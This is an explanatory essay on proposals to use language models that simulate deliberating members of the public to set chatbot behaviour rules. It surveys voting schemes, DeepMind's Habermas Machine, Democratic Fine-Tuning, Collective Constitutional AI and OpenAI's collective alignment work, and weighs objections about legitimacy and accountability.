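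Some evidence suggests that quadratic voting helps minorities as intended. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting on Four California Propositions* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) tested it with two samples of California residents, using four proposals prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Minorities won some of the votes. Measured total welfare was higher than under majority voting, and inequality in welfare was lower.

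Simulation removes the trading problem but makes another one worse, because the model now has to predict how strongly people feel as well as which side they are on. Park and colleagues found in their interview study that simulated answers vary too little. If the model simulated the four opponents of the jokes as only mildly opposed, each would buy one vote and A would win 6 to 4, even though the model had placed everyone on the correct side.

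The size of the budget also limits how small a minority can win. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of people have a strong preference and 60% have a weak opposing one. In a group of 100, if the 60 buy one vote each, the ten need seven votes each to win, which takes 49 credits per person. With nine credits each, they could buy only three votes each and would lose by 60 to 30. Developers who set the budget therefore decide how much strong feelings should count. Strong feelings are not always good reasons, and quadratic voting gives the same extra weight to people who fear harm as to people who hate their neighbors.

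### Merging constitutions in pairs

In May 2023, two months after Leike's proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments with democratic ways to set rules for AI. Scott Viteri, a researcher at Stanford, responded with *Democratic AI Constitution: Round-Robin Debate and Synthesis* (2023), a LessWrong post describing a method that combines whole constitutions instead of counting votes.

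In this method, each voter proposes a constitution. A language model picks two of them, simulates a debate between their supporters, and writes a merged constitution that both sides would accept. It repeats this until one constitution is left.

Viteri demonstrated the method with groups in place of individual voters. He had the model list many demographic and political groups, choose the five most common, and write the best constitution from each one's point of view. The five were millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. The model merged the millennials' constitution with the women's and the conservatives' with the liberals', then merged the two results. It stopped there, writing that adding other groups would require more debate, so the environmentalists' constitution was left out.

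If the model had continued, the environmentalists would have had too much influence instead of none. If each merger gives equal weight to its two sides, a group's share of the final text is 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of mergers its constitution has gone through. The environmentalists' constitution would go through one merger and make up half of the final text, while the other four groups' constitutions would go through three and make up an eighth each. If the groups joined one at a time, the last to join would have a half, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and the first two a sixteenth each.

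Developers could correct this by telling the model how many people each text represents, so that the last merger gives the combined text four times the weight of the environmentalists' text. They could also choose the order at random, which would give each group the same share on average but still weight the groups unequally in any single result. Both corrections assume that a model can merge two texts in a given proportion, and the demonstration gives little reason to think it can. Viteri thought the model had done little more than list everyone's ideas together, but it had also lost some. The first merger dropped limited government from the conservatives' constitution, and the second dropped the rule of law, along with the women's explicit demand for gender equality. Sustainability remained because the millennials had also asked for it.

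Two commenters thought the method relied too much on the model. One complained that it left most of the work to an all-powerful black box and used internet text to represent the range of human opinion. This commenter wanted to ask more of users at every stage. The thread also included a quote from a new paper about Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The paper warned that replacing participants with simulations could amplify existing biases, and that people would lose the mutual understanding they gain from deliberating. It accepted vote prediction only as a way to amplify what participants say.

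Viteri agreed with the commenters and suggested letting voters replace any debate or merger with their own version. He saw a difficulty with this, because every change to an early merger alters all the later ones, so with many users the final constitution would never settle. The alternative was to keep every version and let people vote among them, but there would be far too many to read. He therefore proposed that each voter write a paragraph or pick an existing constitution, and that the system divide the vote according to similarity. Constitution i would receive

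exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T),

where dᵢ measures how much it differs from the voter's text and T sets how widely the vote spreads. When T is small, nearly all of the vote goes to the closest match.

This brings people back into the process, but near-copies of a constitution can split its support. If a popular constitution exists in ten almost identical versions, each gets about a tenth of the support, and a less popular constitution with no copies can win. Such copies would be common because every edit would add another version.

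### Drafting a statement that a group will accept

Leike cited a DeepMind paper as a first step in the direction he proposed. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues used a language model to write statements that a group of people with different opinions would accept.

The researchers recruited 3,211 people in Britain, divided them into 746 groups, and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote a short opinion. A fine-tuned language model used the group's opinions to draft 16 possible consensus statements. A reward model used one person's opinion at a time to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. A social welfare function combined these individual scores into one group score for each draft. Participants then rated the highest-scoring draft from 1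 to 7.

For predicted scores u₁ to uₙ, the function was

W(α) = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied people. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where this formula is undefined, the researchers used the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. As α approaches infinity, only the lowest score matters.

Suppose the model predicts that five people will give draft X scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and that all five will give draft Y a 5.

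| Value of α | Draft X | Draft Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | X |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | X |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | Y |
| Infinity | 2.0 | 5.0 | Y |

In the experiment, however, the choice of function did not reliably change the average rating or the least satisfied person's rating. Bakker and colleagues found that statements chosen for the highest average already took account of minority views. Another likely reason is that the 16 drafts resembled each other, and a rule can choose only among the drafts the model has written. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tries to avoid this limit by applying a fairness rule to every token as the model writes.

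Participants preferred their favorite statement from the model to their favorite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. About half the discussions started with people on both sides, and in 41% of those, at least one of the model's statements won at least mild agreement from everyone. For some statements, the researchers secretly withheld some participants' opinions from the model. Those participants agreed with the statements less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, so the model was responding to the particular group rather than just writing statements that everybody likes.

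### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next version replaced scores with rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team, gives one reason for the change. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Simulated participants have nothing to gain from exaggerating, but a model that learned from people who exaggerate may still do so.

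The Habermas Machine holds a simulated election. One model drafts the candidates, and another predicts how each group member would rank them. The Schulze method then uses these rankings to compare the candidates in pairs and select a winner. If one candidate beats every other, as the gentler joke did, it wins. The method also prevents exact copies of a candidate from splitting the vote, which would remove part of the problem in Viteri's scheme.

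The group's real members then rank four statements that each won a separate simulated election, and each member writes a private criticism of the top-ranked statement. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, they trained one member as a mediator and offered a bonus for statements that the others preferred. The others preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the system would beat a skilled one. But the system wrote its statements in seconds, while the humans needed several minutes.

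The process also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, and this gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't grow in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

The researchers checked whether the statements ignored minorities. Minorities averaged 29% of a group's members, and by a measure based on the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Opinions still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

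The results held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, although the assembly heard no expert testimony. Participants' support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

In both DeepMind systems, the simulated election only decided which drafts real participants would see, and the participants could reject a bad one within minutes. In Leike's scheme, the model would also supply the opinions, the criticisms and the final votes. The experiments therefore support this way of combining opinions, but they don't show whether it would work when nobody is there to correct it.

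### A guaranteed veto for minorities

Even with an average weight of 0.36, a minority can be overridden in a particular discussion. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. They imagine a model that writes 100 summaries, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the method treats them as a single candidate, and the insulting summary can win if a slight majority prefers it.

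Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. Suppose a share s of the voters all prefer a large set of other statements to statement a. They can block a if

share of possible statements in that set > 1 − s + ε,

where ε is a small margin of error. With ε at zero, 40% of the voters can block any statement if they agree that more than 60% of the possible statements are better. In the example of the insult, even 2% of the voters could block it, because they prefer the other 99% of statements.

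This standard does not help the four opponents of jokes about nationality if A and B are the only choices. To block A, they must prefer more than 60% of the possibilities to it, and B is only half. If the model also drafts eight compromises that each side prefers to the other side's policy, the four prefer 90% of the possibilities to A and can block it. The six can block B in the same way, so the panel must choose a compromise. The veto therefore depends on the model's ability to generate acceptable alternatives.

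A minority's ability to block a kind of statement also depends on how often the model writes it. If 99 of the model's 100 drafts insult the minority, the minority can't block them. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, picking voters at random and having the model write from each one's point of view, which would raise all the questions about fidelity again.

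The researchers tested their standard on preferences ChatGPT generated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell far short of the standard. Models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but they did much less well when developers had not adapted them to the relevant population.

### Several answers instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to represent a population proportionally with a short list of statements instead of a single one. Their team was one of ten that OpenAI chose to fund from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) and the list of funded projects.

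If 100 people get five statements, the method assigns 20 people to each. It guarantees that no group of 20 or more is ignored. A group counts as ignored if all its members would rate some other statement at, say, 6 or higher, but each was assigned a statement they rated below 6. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those that participants suggest.

Fish and colleagues proved this for an imaginary model that perfectly predicts how much a given person would like a new statement and which statement would best satisfy a given group. They then tested how well GPT-type models do this in practice. In a pilot on abortion policy, they drew five statements from the written opinions of 100 Americans and showed them to another 100. Of the second group, 84 said their assigned statement represented their view excellently or exceptionally well, and only one felt less than well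 represented. The later version in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) often produced several statements covering similar opinions, partly because many people had supplied only a few points.

Such a list would help with one of Leike's first examples, what a chatbot should say to someone who asks about abortion, because the chatbot can describe several views. The list is less useful to Ana, because ChatGPT must either write her joke or refuse.

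The newest work, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026), applies similar guarantees to simulated people. It considers a chatbot that consults simulated members of the public before answering a controversial question. Developers might simulate 1,000 people but have time to question only ten for each answer, so they need a fair way to choose the ten.

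In the simplest version, all 1,000 simulated people answer first. Each person they represent has a budget of 1, and each of the ten places costs 100. The program first looks for answers that people would rate very highly, then gradually lowers the standard. An answer gets a place whenever its supporters can together pay 100, so a group of 300 people who think alike can afford three places. A faster version predicts people's views and picks the ten before anyone answers.

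Kraiczy and colleagues proved that the ten answers approximately represent the whole population, and that the number of simulated people needed grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. But they made strong assumptions to prove this. They described a person's view on a question and each possible answer as lists of numbers, and assumed that multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the person's rating of that answer. They also assumed that everyone has an ideal answer and that developers simulate a random sample of the population. The guarantee weakens as the simulated people diverge from the real ones. In their experiments on politics and personal advice, the researchers had no ratings from real people, so they could only check whether the chosen answers represented the simulated people.

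They left the last step, turning the ten answers into one, for future work. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of this field, notes more broadly that researchers have barely explored what such methods assume about how people handle conflicting preferences, learn and persuade each other. A simulated discussion is supposed to reproduce these behaviors.

### How aggregation can preserve existing power

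Leike thought it natural to choose background texts in proportion to the people alive today, but he saw the possible reproduction of existing power structures as the greatest risk of aggregation.

Equal votes do not prevent this, because some people have more influence before the vote. Bakker and colleagues warn that participants may favor well-written statements, which would give confident or authoritative people more say over the consensus. If a retired judge writes three polished paragraphs and a cleaner writes one hesitant sentence, a model that drafts from both has more of the judge's reasoning to use. Developers could have an assistant help everyone express their views equally well, though the assistant might add views that people don't hold.

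Quadratic voting can also preserve inequality because people who have learned that complaining achieves nothing may spend few credits, even on a policy that harms them. A faithful simulation would reproduce this restraint, and their votes would be counted as if they hardly cared.

Whoever chooses the voting rule can influence the verdict. Leike suggested running the deliberation several times with different rules to see whether the verdict changes. In the example with ten participants and two policies, the majority vote allows jokes about nationality, but the quadratic vote forbids them. A company that saw both results could adopt whichever rule gave the answer it wanted, so it should have to announce the rule before the panel meets.

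## How a simulated verdict would reach a trained model, and what laboratories did instead

A verdict doesn't change a chatbot until somebody uses it in training. In the panel of ten that considered Ana's request, four simulated participants wanted ChatGPT to refuse, four wanted the joke she asked for, and two wanted a gentler joke. The gentler joke beat each of the other answers by 6 to 4. Developers could turn this result into an example for the model to copy, a ranking of answers or a written rule, each of which keeps a different part of what the panel decided.

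### Examples, rankings and rules

The simplest method is to pair Ana's request with the gentler joke and fine-tune the chatbot to make that answer more likely. The example contains only the request and the answer, so a panel that voted 10 to 0, or one that chose the gentler joke for completely different reasons, would have produced the same example.

Developers could preserve minority views by training on all ten first choices. The chatbot would then learn to refuse such requests 40% of the time, write the original joke 40% of the time and write the gentler one 20% of the time. These rates match the panel's opinions, but Ana would get an answer that lost the vote 80% of the time.

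The missing reasons matter most when the chatbot gets a request that no panel has considered. If the gentler joke won because the bride's family would be in the room, the example shouldn't encourage the same joke in a company newsletter. In his July 2023 interview with AXRP, Leike said he didn't think anyone knew why models extend their training to some new situations and not others. InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in other languages even though its training examples were almost entirely in English. But ChatGPT, which had learned to refuse to help with crimes, often helped if the user asked it to play a role.

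To use a ranking, developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a participant prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If developers enter all ten votes, the reward model learns from a 6–4 result to score the gentler joke ln(6/4), or about 0.41, above a refusal. With a 9–1 result, the gap would be about 2.2, so it reflects the size of the minority. If developers enter only the verdict, the gentler joke appears to win every time, and training keeps widening the gap.

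Even when the scores record the minority, the next step can nearly erase it. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In theory, the best chatbot under that penalty satisfies

new odds of a over b = earlier odds × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers were equally likely before and β is 0.1, a 6–4 vote produces odds of about 58 to 1. Leike described this tendency to AXRP as aligning a model to the "highest mode of the labeler pool".

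Combining votes also hides uncertainty. Suppose developers run ten panels and 60% of all participants prefer the gentler joke to a refusal. Every panel may have split 6 to 4, which would suggest a stable disagreement, or six panels may have been unanimous for the joke and four unanimous against it, so that the verdict depended on the panel. The reward model would learn the same difference in score between the joke and the refusal in either case.

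Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, add that it is very hard to trace a chatbot's answer back to the comparisons that influenced it. For example, a wedding guest who disliked a joke written by a chatbot would struggle to find out which panel had influenced it.

Finally, panels could decide the text of a constitution. A panel might agree on the rule "Joke about nationality only gently, and only if the people concerned will probably enjoy it." The rule keeps some of the panel's reasoning, and anyone can read it. But it doesn't record that four participants wanted a refusal, and the model has to interpret "gently" and "probably" in each new case.

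Klingefjord and colleagues illustrated the problem with a conversation with a parent whose child didn't want to take Ritalin. They asked Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, to choose the most relevant constitutional principle for each of its replies. When the parent wrote of being overwhelmed, it chose a principle about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives little idea of what to say. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

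Developers could reduce these losses by including the panel's main reason in each example, using votes instead of verdicts, and leaving out questions whose verdict changes from one panel to the next.

### Human review before training

Leike suggested that if a panel disagreed with ChatGPT's actual answer, the company could send the case to human reviewers before using it in training. This would be affordable even at a large scale. If 10% of a million panels disagreed with ChatGPT and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each case, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight people working full time for a year.

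Ten minutes isn't enough to read a long discussion, so reviewers would need help. Leike thought his scheme fitted well with recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. For example, an assistant could show the reviewer the arguments that changed participants' minds.

But reviewers would see only disagreements. If the chatbot and the simulated participants share a bias, the panel will approve a biased answer and nobody will check it. Sending reviewers a random sample of the agreements would catch some of these cases. The proposal also includes no criteria for reviewers. Letting them reject any verdict they dislike would return the decision to the company, while letting them check only whether the panel understood the question and heard the main arguments would leave it with the panel.

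### When the simulation learns from its own verdicts

A company might train its next model on a set of verdicts and later use that model to play the participants. Mistakes in early verdicts could then recur in later ones.

Suppose 45% of real people would allow jokes about nationality, but the first simulated panel allows them by mistake. The new model learns that such jokes are acceptable. When it plays participants, a share w of their opinion comes from what the model itself has learned to prefer, and the rest comes from the people it imitates. Support in the next panel is then

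s = (1 − w) × 0.45 + w × 1.

If w is 0.2, support is 56%, so the second panel also allows the jokes, and its verdict goes into the next round of training. If the first panel had forbidden the jokes, the last term would be zero, support would be 36%, and the ban would last. In this example, later panels repeat the first verdict whenever w is above about 0.09. Because the panels would agree with each other, a mistaken verdict could look reliable.

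The real value of w is unknown, but some evidence suggests it isn't zero. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared simulated participants with the real ones in America in One Room, a deliberative poll. None of the models changed its beliefs the way the real participants did. The simulated participants tended to conform to the model's own stereotypes instead of reasoning from the information they received. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports evidence that standard alignment training might reduce the range of opinions a model expresses. If so, each round of training on verdicts could make dissenters harder to simulate.

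Fresh recordings would help because the model would have to predict what new people say. Before retraining, developers could also run the old simulation on the same questions and measure how far it had drifted from what those people said. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on transcripts of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and city council sessions, labelled with actions such as proposing a motion. This doubled one measure of how closely the models resembled particular speakers. It also cut perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the prediction loss, by 67%, so the loss fell by about 1.1 per token. But members of courts, boards and councils speak often and in set forms, so ordinary citizens may be harder to model.

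Developers could also start each new simulation from a pre-trained model that had never learned from verdicts. This would remove the most direct feedback, though some could still come through newer internet text, which contains many chatbot answers. Neither measure would undo the influence a chatbot had already had on the real people in the recordings.

### Democratic Fine-Tuning and its moral graph

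Leike didn't go on to build the scheme at OpenAI, where his team was trying to build an AI that could do alignment research. When AXRP asked him in July 2023 what research by other groups would help his team, he first mentioned a "fair and legitimate process" for eliciting society's values.

By then, OpenAI had announced its grants for democratic inputs to AI. It asked for ways to involve the public in setting rules, so a team could complete its project without training a model. One grant went to Democratic Fine-Tuning, a project from a research group called the Meaning Alignment Institute. Ryan Lowe, whom Leike had credited with the idea of assembling his proposal's panels by clustering, later wrote the main paper on Democratic Fine-Tuning with Klingefjord and Edelman. Lowe did most of his work on the paper while still at OpenAI.

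The participants were Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4 interviewed each of them about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking ChatGPT for advice about an abortion. It asked what ChatGPT should pay attention to, rather than which answer it should give, and tried to get past slogans to the reasons behind them. If it had asked Tom about Ana's joke, he might have begun with "People should lighten up" and ended by saying that good teasing makes someone feel included. GPT-4 then summarized each person's reasons on a "values card", which the person could edit.

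GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. For example, participants broadly agreed that igniting a difficult child's curiosity was wiser than imposing discipline. These judgments form the moral graph, a record of which values people consider wiser in which situations.

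Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B and another thinks D is wiser than A, D benefits from both judgments. In the abortion case, the value most common among people who had considered or had an abortion rose in the ranking as more judgments came in. It fell slightly when the researchers counted votes instead. Ranking values this way can give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand.

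A moral graph records reasons and situations that a label would leave out, and building one doesn't require predicting what people would want if they were wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues objected that CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must infer, and they preferred to record what people say they care about. But the participants never talked to each other, and GPT-4 wrote the stories that helped them compare values. The researchers acknowledged that a convincing story might sway people. Still, the model had much less influence than it would in Leike's scheme, because no simulated person voted.

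The Meaning Alignment Institute didn't train a model on this graph during the project. Its *OpenAI x DFT* set out a plan to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT and warned that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had real consequences. The later paper also left training for future work. It suggested having people or a model rate answers by the highest-ranked value for the situation, or training a reward model on the order of the values.

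Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, described the institute's next step as generating synthetic data based on theories of moral learning. In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model built on Meta's Llama. According to its model card, developers used a chain of prompts to work out what mattered in each situation and trained the model on the resulting conversations. The values in its training data therefore came from a language model instead of from the Americans the institute had interviewed.

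The Meaning Alignment Institute's later research program is closer to Leike's idea. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the institute imagines AI representatives that understand their constituents' values and negotiate for them in real time.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic did train a model on the public's answers. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used the website Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They didn't discuss the rules in a group, and none of them were simulated.

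In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) selected rules according to the votes and grouped them by hand. Four of the researchers then rewrote the rules as principles for a constitution. The team trained one model on this public constitution and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's principles. As far as they knew, theirs was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input.

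The model was an experiment. When Anthropic announced the results in October 2023, Claude, the model it offered to customers, still used a constitution that the company's employees had put together. A real public had a small influence on a released model in 2024, when Anthropic added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

Critics disagree about what kind of vote this was. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the public model performed as well as the standard model or even better, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Klingefjord and colleagues call it "bridging", which favors statements that are popular across groups with different opinions. Suppose a rule allowing any joke about nationality wins support from 55 of the 60 people in one group and 5 of the 40 in another, while a rule allowing only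 gentle jokes wins 35 in the first group and 24 in the second. The rule allowing any joke has more votes, 60 to 59, but bridging favors the gentle-joke rule, which has a majority in both groups.

Bridging gives a minority some protection, but it can favor statements too vague for anyone to oppose. Klingefjord and colleagues list some that the process produced, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", neither of which would help a model decide what to tell Ana.

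Meta also consulted real people, using deliberative polls to develop rules on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, according to *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024). Those rules govern how users treat each other rather than how a model answers.

### OpenAI's public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. After pilot studies in which people reviewed model behavior, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the document with public opinion. Participants from many countries each ranked four possible answers to a request and explained their choices. They worked alone, so the study collected considered opinions but involved no deliberation between people.

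The researchers had a model interpret the Model Spec and rank the same answers by it, but they did not use a model to simulate members of the public. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the text and tested whether those changes brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

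OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. This resembles the human check that Leike proposed, but staff reviewed general rules instead of individual verdicts. They also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company didn't show participants the final proposals, so it couldn't confirm that it had understood their views correctly.

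The study also had a mild form of the feedback problem. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data and thought this had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. The automated proposals depended on that interpretation, so a different model could have led to different proposals.

The direct result was a set of changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI didn't report training a model on the participants' rankings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI also says there that it is putting resources into collective alignment and similar ways of consulting the public, so that people keep control over AI's behavior.

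### What OpenAI means by deliberative alignment

In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI training method, the deliberation takes place within one model. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers write a specification and collect requests that raise difficult moral questions. They then show a reasoning model the specification and ask it to think hard about each request. Training on this reasoning teaches the model to apply the specification without seeing it.

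The phrase originally had a more public meaning. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Deliberative Alignment Forum that began meeting in March 2023, the month of Leike's proposal. The forum brought together people working on public participation and AI, including Tyna Eloundou, who later worked on OpenAI's collective alignment study.

Deliberative alignment addresses the problem of scale that led Leike to propose simulation. He would have simulated people with different values discussing each case, whereas deliberative alignment has one model decide how the rules apply. This is simpler and takes less computation, and the model can consider reasons written into the specification. But if the rules don't settle whether Ana's joke is acceptable, there is no simulated Tom to disagree with the model's interpretation.

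### Models trained on simulated discussion

No AI laboratory appears to have trained a released model on the deliberations of a simulated public. Searches of the research literature turned up no example, although companies don't publish everything about how they train their models.

Researchers have trained models on simulated conversations of other kinds. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes Stable Alignment, a 2023 method in which several models simulate social interactions and another model learns from them through imitation and self-criticism. In the closest case, *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues had two copies of an open model, Qwen3-14B, discuss invented dilemmas while playing people with opposing priorities, such as low cost and high quality. Another model decided whether they had agreed and scored the solution from 0 to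 5. The researchers then trained one of the copies to negotiate in ways that led to higher scores.

The trained model became much better at resolving conflicts and kept its general ability. But the characters were invented, and the scores measured how well a solution served "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. No member of the public chose that ideal or supplied any of the opinions.

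The method would also have to change before anyone used it to imitate a public. Anantaprayoon and colleagues scored a negotiation zero if the two sides hadn't agreed within seven turns. This trains a model to reach agreement, but a faithful simulation of Tom would sometimes have to let the discussion end in disagreement.

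## Whether a simulated public can have authority

Even a simulated panel that always matched a real one might have no right to decide anything. People often accept decisions they disagree with, such as an election their side lost, because they accept how the decision was made. A verdict has authority in this sense if even people who think it is wrong have a reason to accept it. Tom dislikes the idea of a company producing millions of jokes about nationality, so he would need such a reason to accept a verdict that allows Ana's. An accurate forecast that most people would allow it may not give him one.

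Leike tried to avoid much of this problem by using the simulation only for the many small decisions and leaving the important ones to people. This limit addresses some objections well but strengthens at least one other.

### What people lose by not taking part

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali warn against using language models to automate parts of democracy that are valuable for their own sake. Even an accurate forecast can't fully replace a vote, because most people value voting for more than the leaders and policies it produces. They would object if a government canceled an election because a model had already predicted the winner, even if they trusted the prediction. They would have lost the chance to argue with each other and to hand over power themselves.

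Lazar and Manuali also think that people who disagree deeply and start with unequal power need fair and open procedures to settle their conflicts. They would therefore keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. But they see good uses for them in informal public debate, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* focuses more on what happens to citizens. It contrasts two purposes of civic life, collecting people's preferences and forming people who can govern themselves. In ancient Athens, a lottery filled the council that set the assembly's agenda, and most male citizens served on it for a year. They were only about a tenth of the population, since women, slaves and foreigners were excluded. A few professional administrators could have decided faster, but citizens learned to govern by doing it. Alexis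 de Tocqueville defended juries on similar grounds in the nineteenth century. He thought they were slower than judges and made more legal errors, but taught people to take responsibility for what they do. A better model wouldn't help, because people learn this by sharing responsibility for real consequences with others who must also live with them.

Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister who is now a cyber ambassador, compares handing such work to an AI with sending a robot to the gym. In a Tokyo talk published as archive.tw's *Civic Wave* (2026), Tang said that the robot can lift a lot of weight, but that people go to the gym to gain muscle and make friends. A few months earlier, in archive.tw's *Why Audrey Tang Has No Fear for AI Agents* (2026), Tang used the same comparison to criticize AI systems that optimize for a score while people's own abilities waste away. Another speech on archive.tw,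 whose transcript does not name the speaker, applies the comparison to digital copies of people that deliberate in a simulation. The speaker's example, the Habermas Machine, is a poor fit because real people write the opinions and vote on the statements in that system, and Leike's scheme fits much better.

Connor (2026) makes a related criticism of the voting website Polis. Connor argues that its developers have redefined consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds.

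In Leike's defense, the public would otherwise have no part in the decision about Ana's joke, because OpenAI's employees would write a policy and the model would apply it. A million real panels of 12 people, each meeting for ten hours, would take 120 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 60,000 people. The scheme could even increase participation. If developers checked one verdict in every thousand with a real panel, a million verdicts would bring 12,000 people into a discussion. The OECD's count of real mini-publics, which covers more than four decades, includes just over 80,000 participants.

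People who defend real mini-publics by their results also have trouble rejecting simulated ones. In *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater examines Alexander Guerrero's case for lottocracy, a system in which citizens chosen by lot make the laws. Slater points out that if the case rests on good policy and responsiveness to public opinion, it might support policy-making by AI even more strongly, though Slater thinks both systems lack something important. Anyone who prefers a real panel to a simulated one therefore has to name a benefit other than its decisions. The experience of taking part is an obvious candidate, but a real panel gives it to very few people.

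Leike's limit to small decisions answers much of this objection but leaves one difficulty. Tocqueville thought people learned to govern themselves in great matters by practicing on small ones. Neighbors get that practice when their town argues about where to build a bridge. People get much less of it from ruling on a stranger's wedding joke, because they do not have to live with each other afterward. The loss would become serious if the town council bought the same software to decide about the bridge to save the cost of a meeting.

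### Who answers for a verdict

Leike conceded that when a simulated verdict does harm, people can repair the system but have nobody to blame. Suppose a simulated panel votes to approve a drug that later kills several patients. Besides a repair, their families will want someone to explain the decision, apologize, and perhaps lose a job over it. A simulated participant can produce an explanation and an apology, but it can't lose a job.

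Members of real mini-publics rarely answer for their decisions either. People chosen by lot don't face voters, and jurors usually don't have to explain their verdicts. Responsibility normally falls on the body that acts on the decision. If a ministry adopts an assembly's recommendation, the minister has to defend it in parliament. A company that adopts a simulated verdict could accept responsibility in the same way, and its executives could not then blame the panel.

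This reply works less well for a company than for a government, because voters can remove a government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that much prominent research on AI and democracy, including work funded by AI companies, concentrates on random selection and deliberation. Real mini-publics operate alongside elections, courts, parties and protests, which give people who dislike a decision ways to fight it. If Leike's scheme copies only the panel, people who object to its verdicts can complain, switch to another chatbot or ask a regulator to act, but they can't vote out the company's managers.

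A company could compensate for some of this by binding itself in advance. In Tokyo, Tang argued that organizers should tell people exactly how their contributions will affect a decision, and that governments should commit to limits that even a popular vote cannot override, such as a refusal to censor everything online. For a chatbot, the company could publish which verdicts it will follow automatically, which a named executive must approve, and which it will never adopt.

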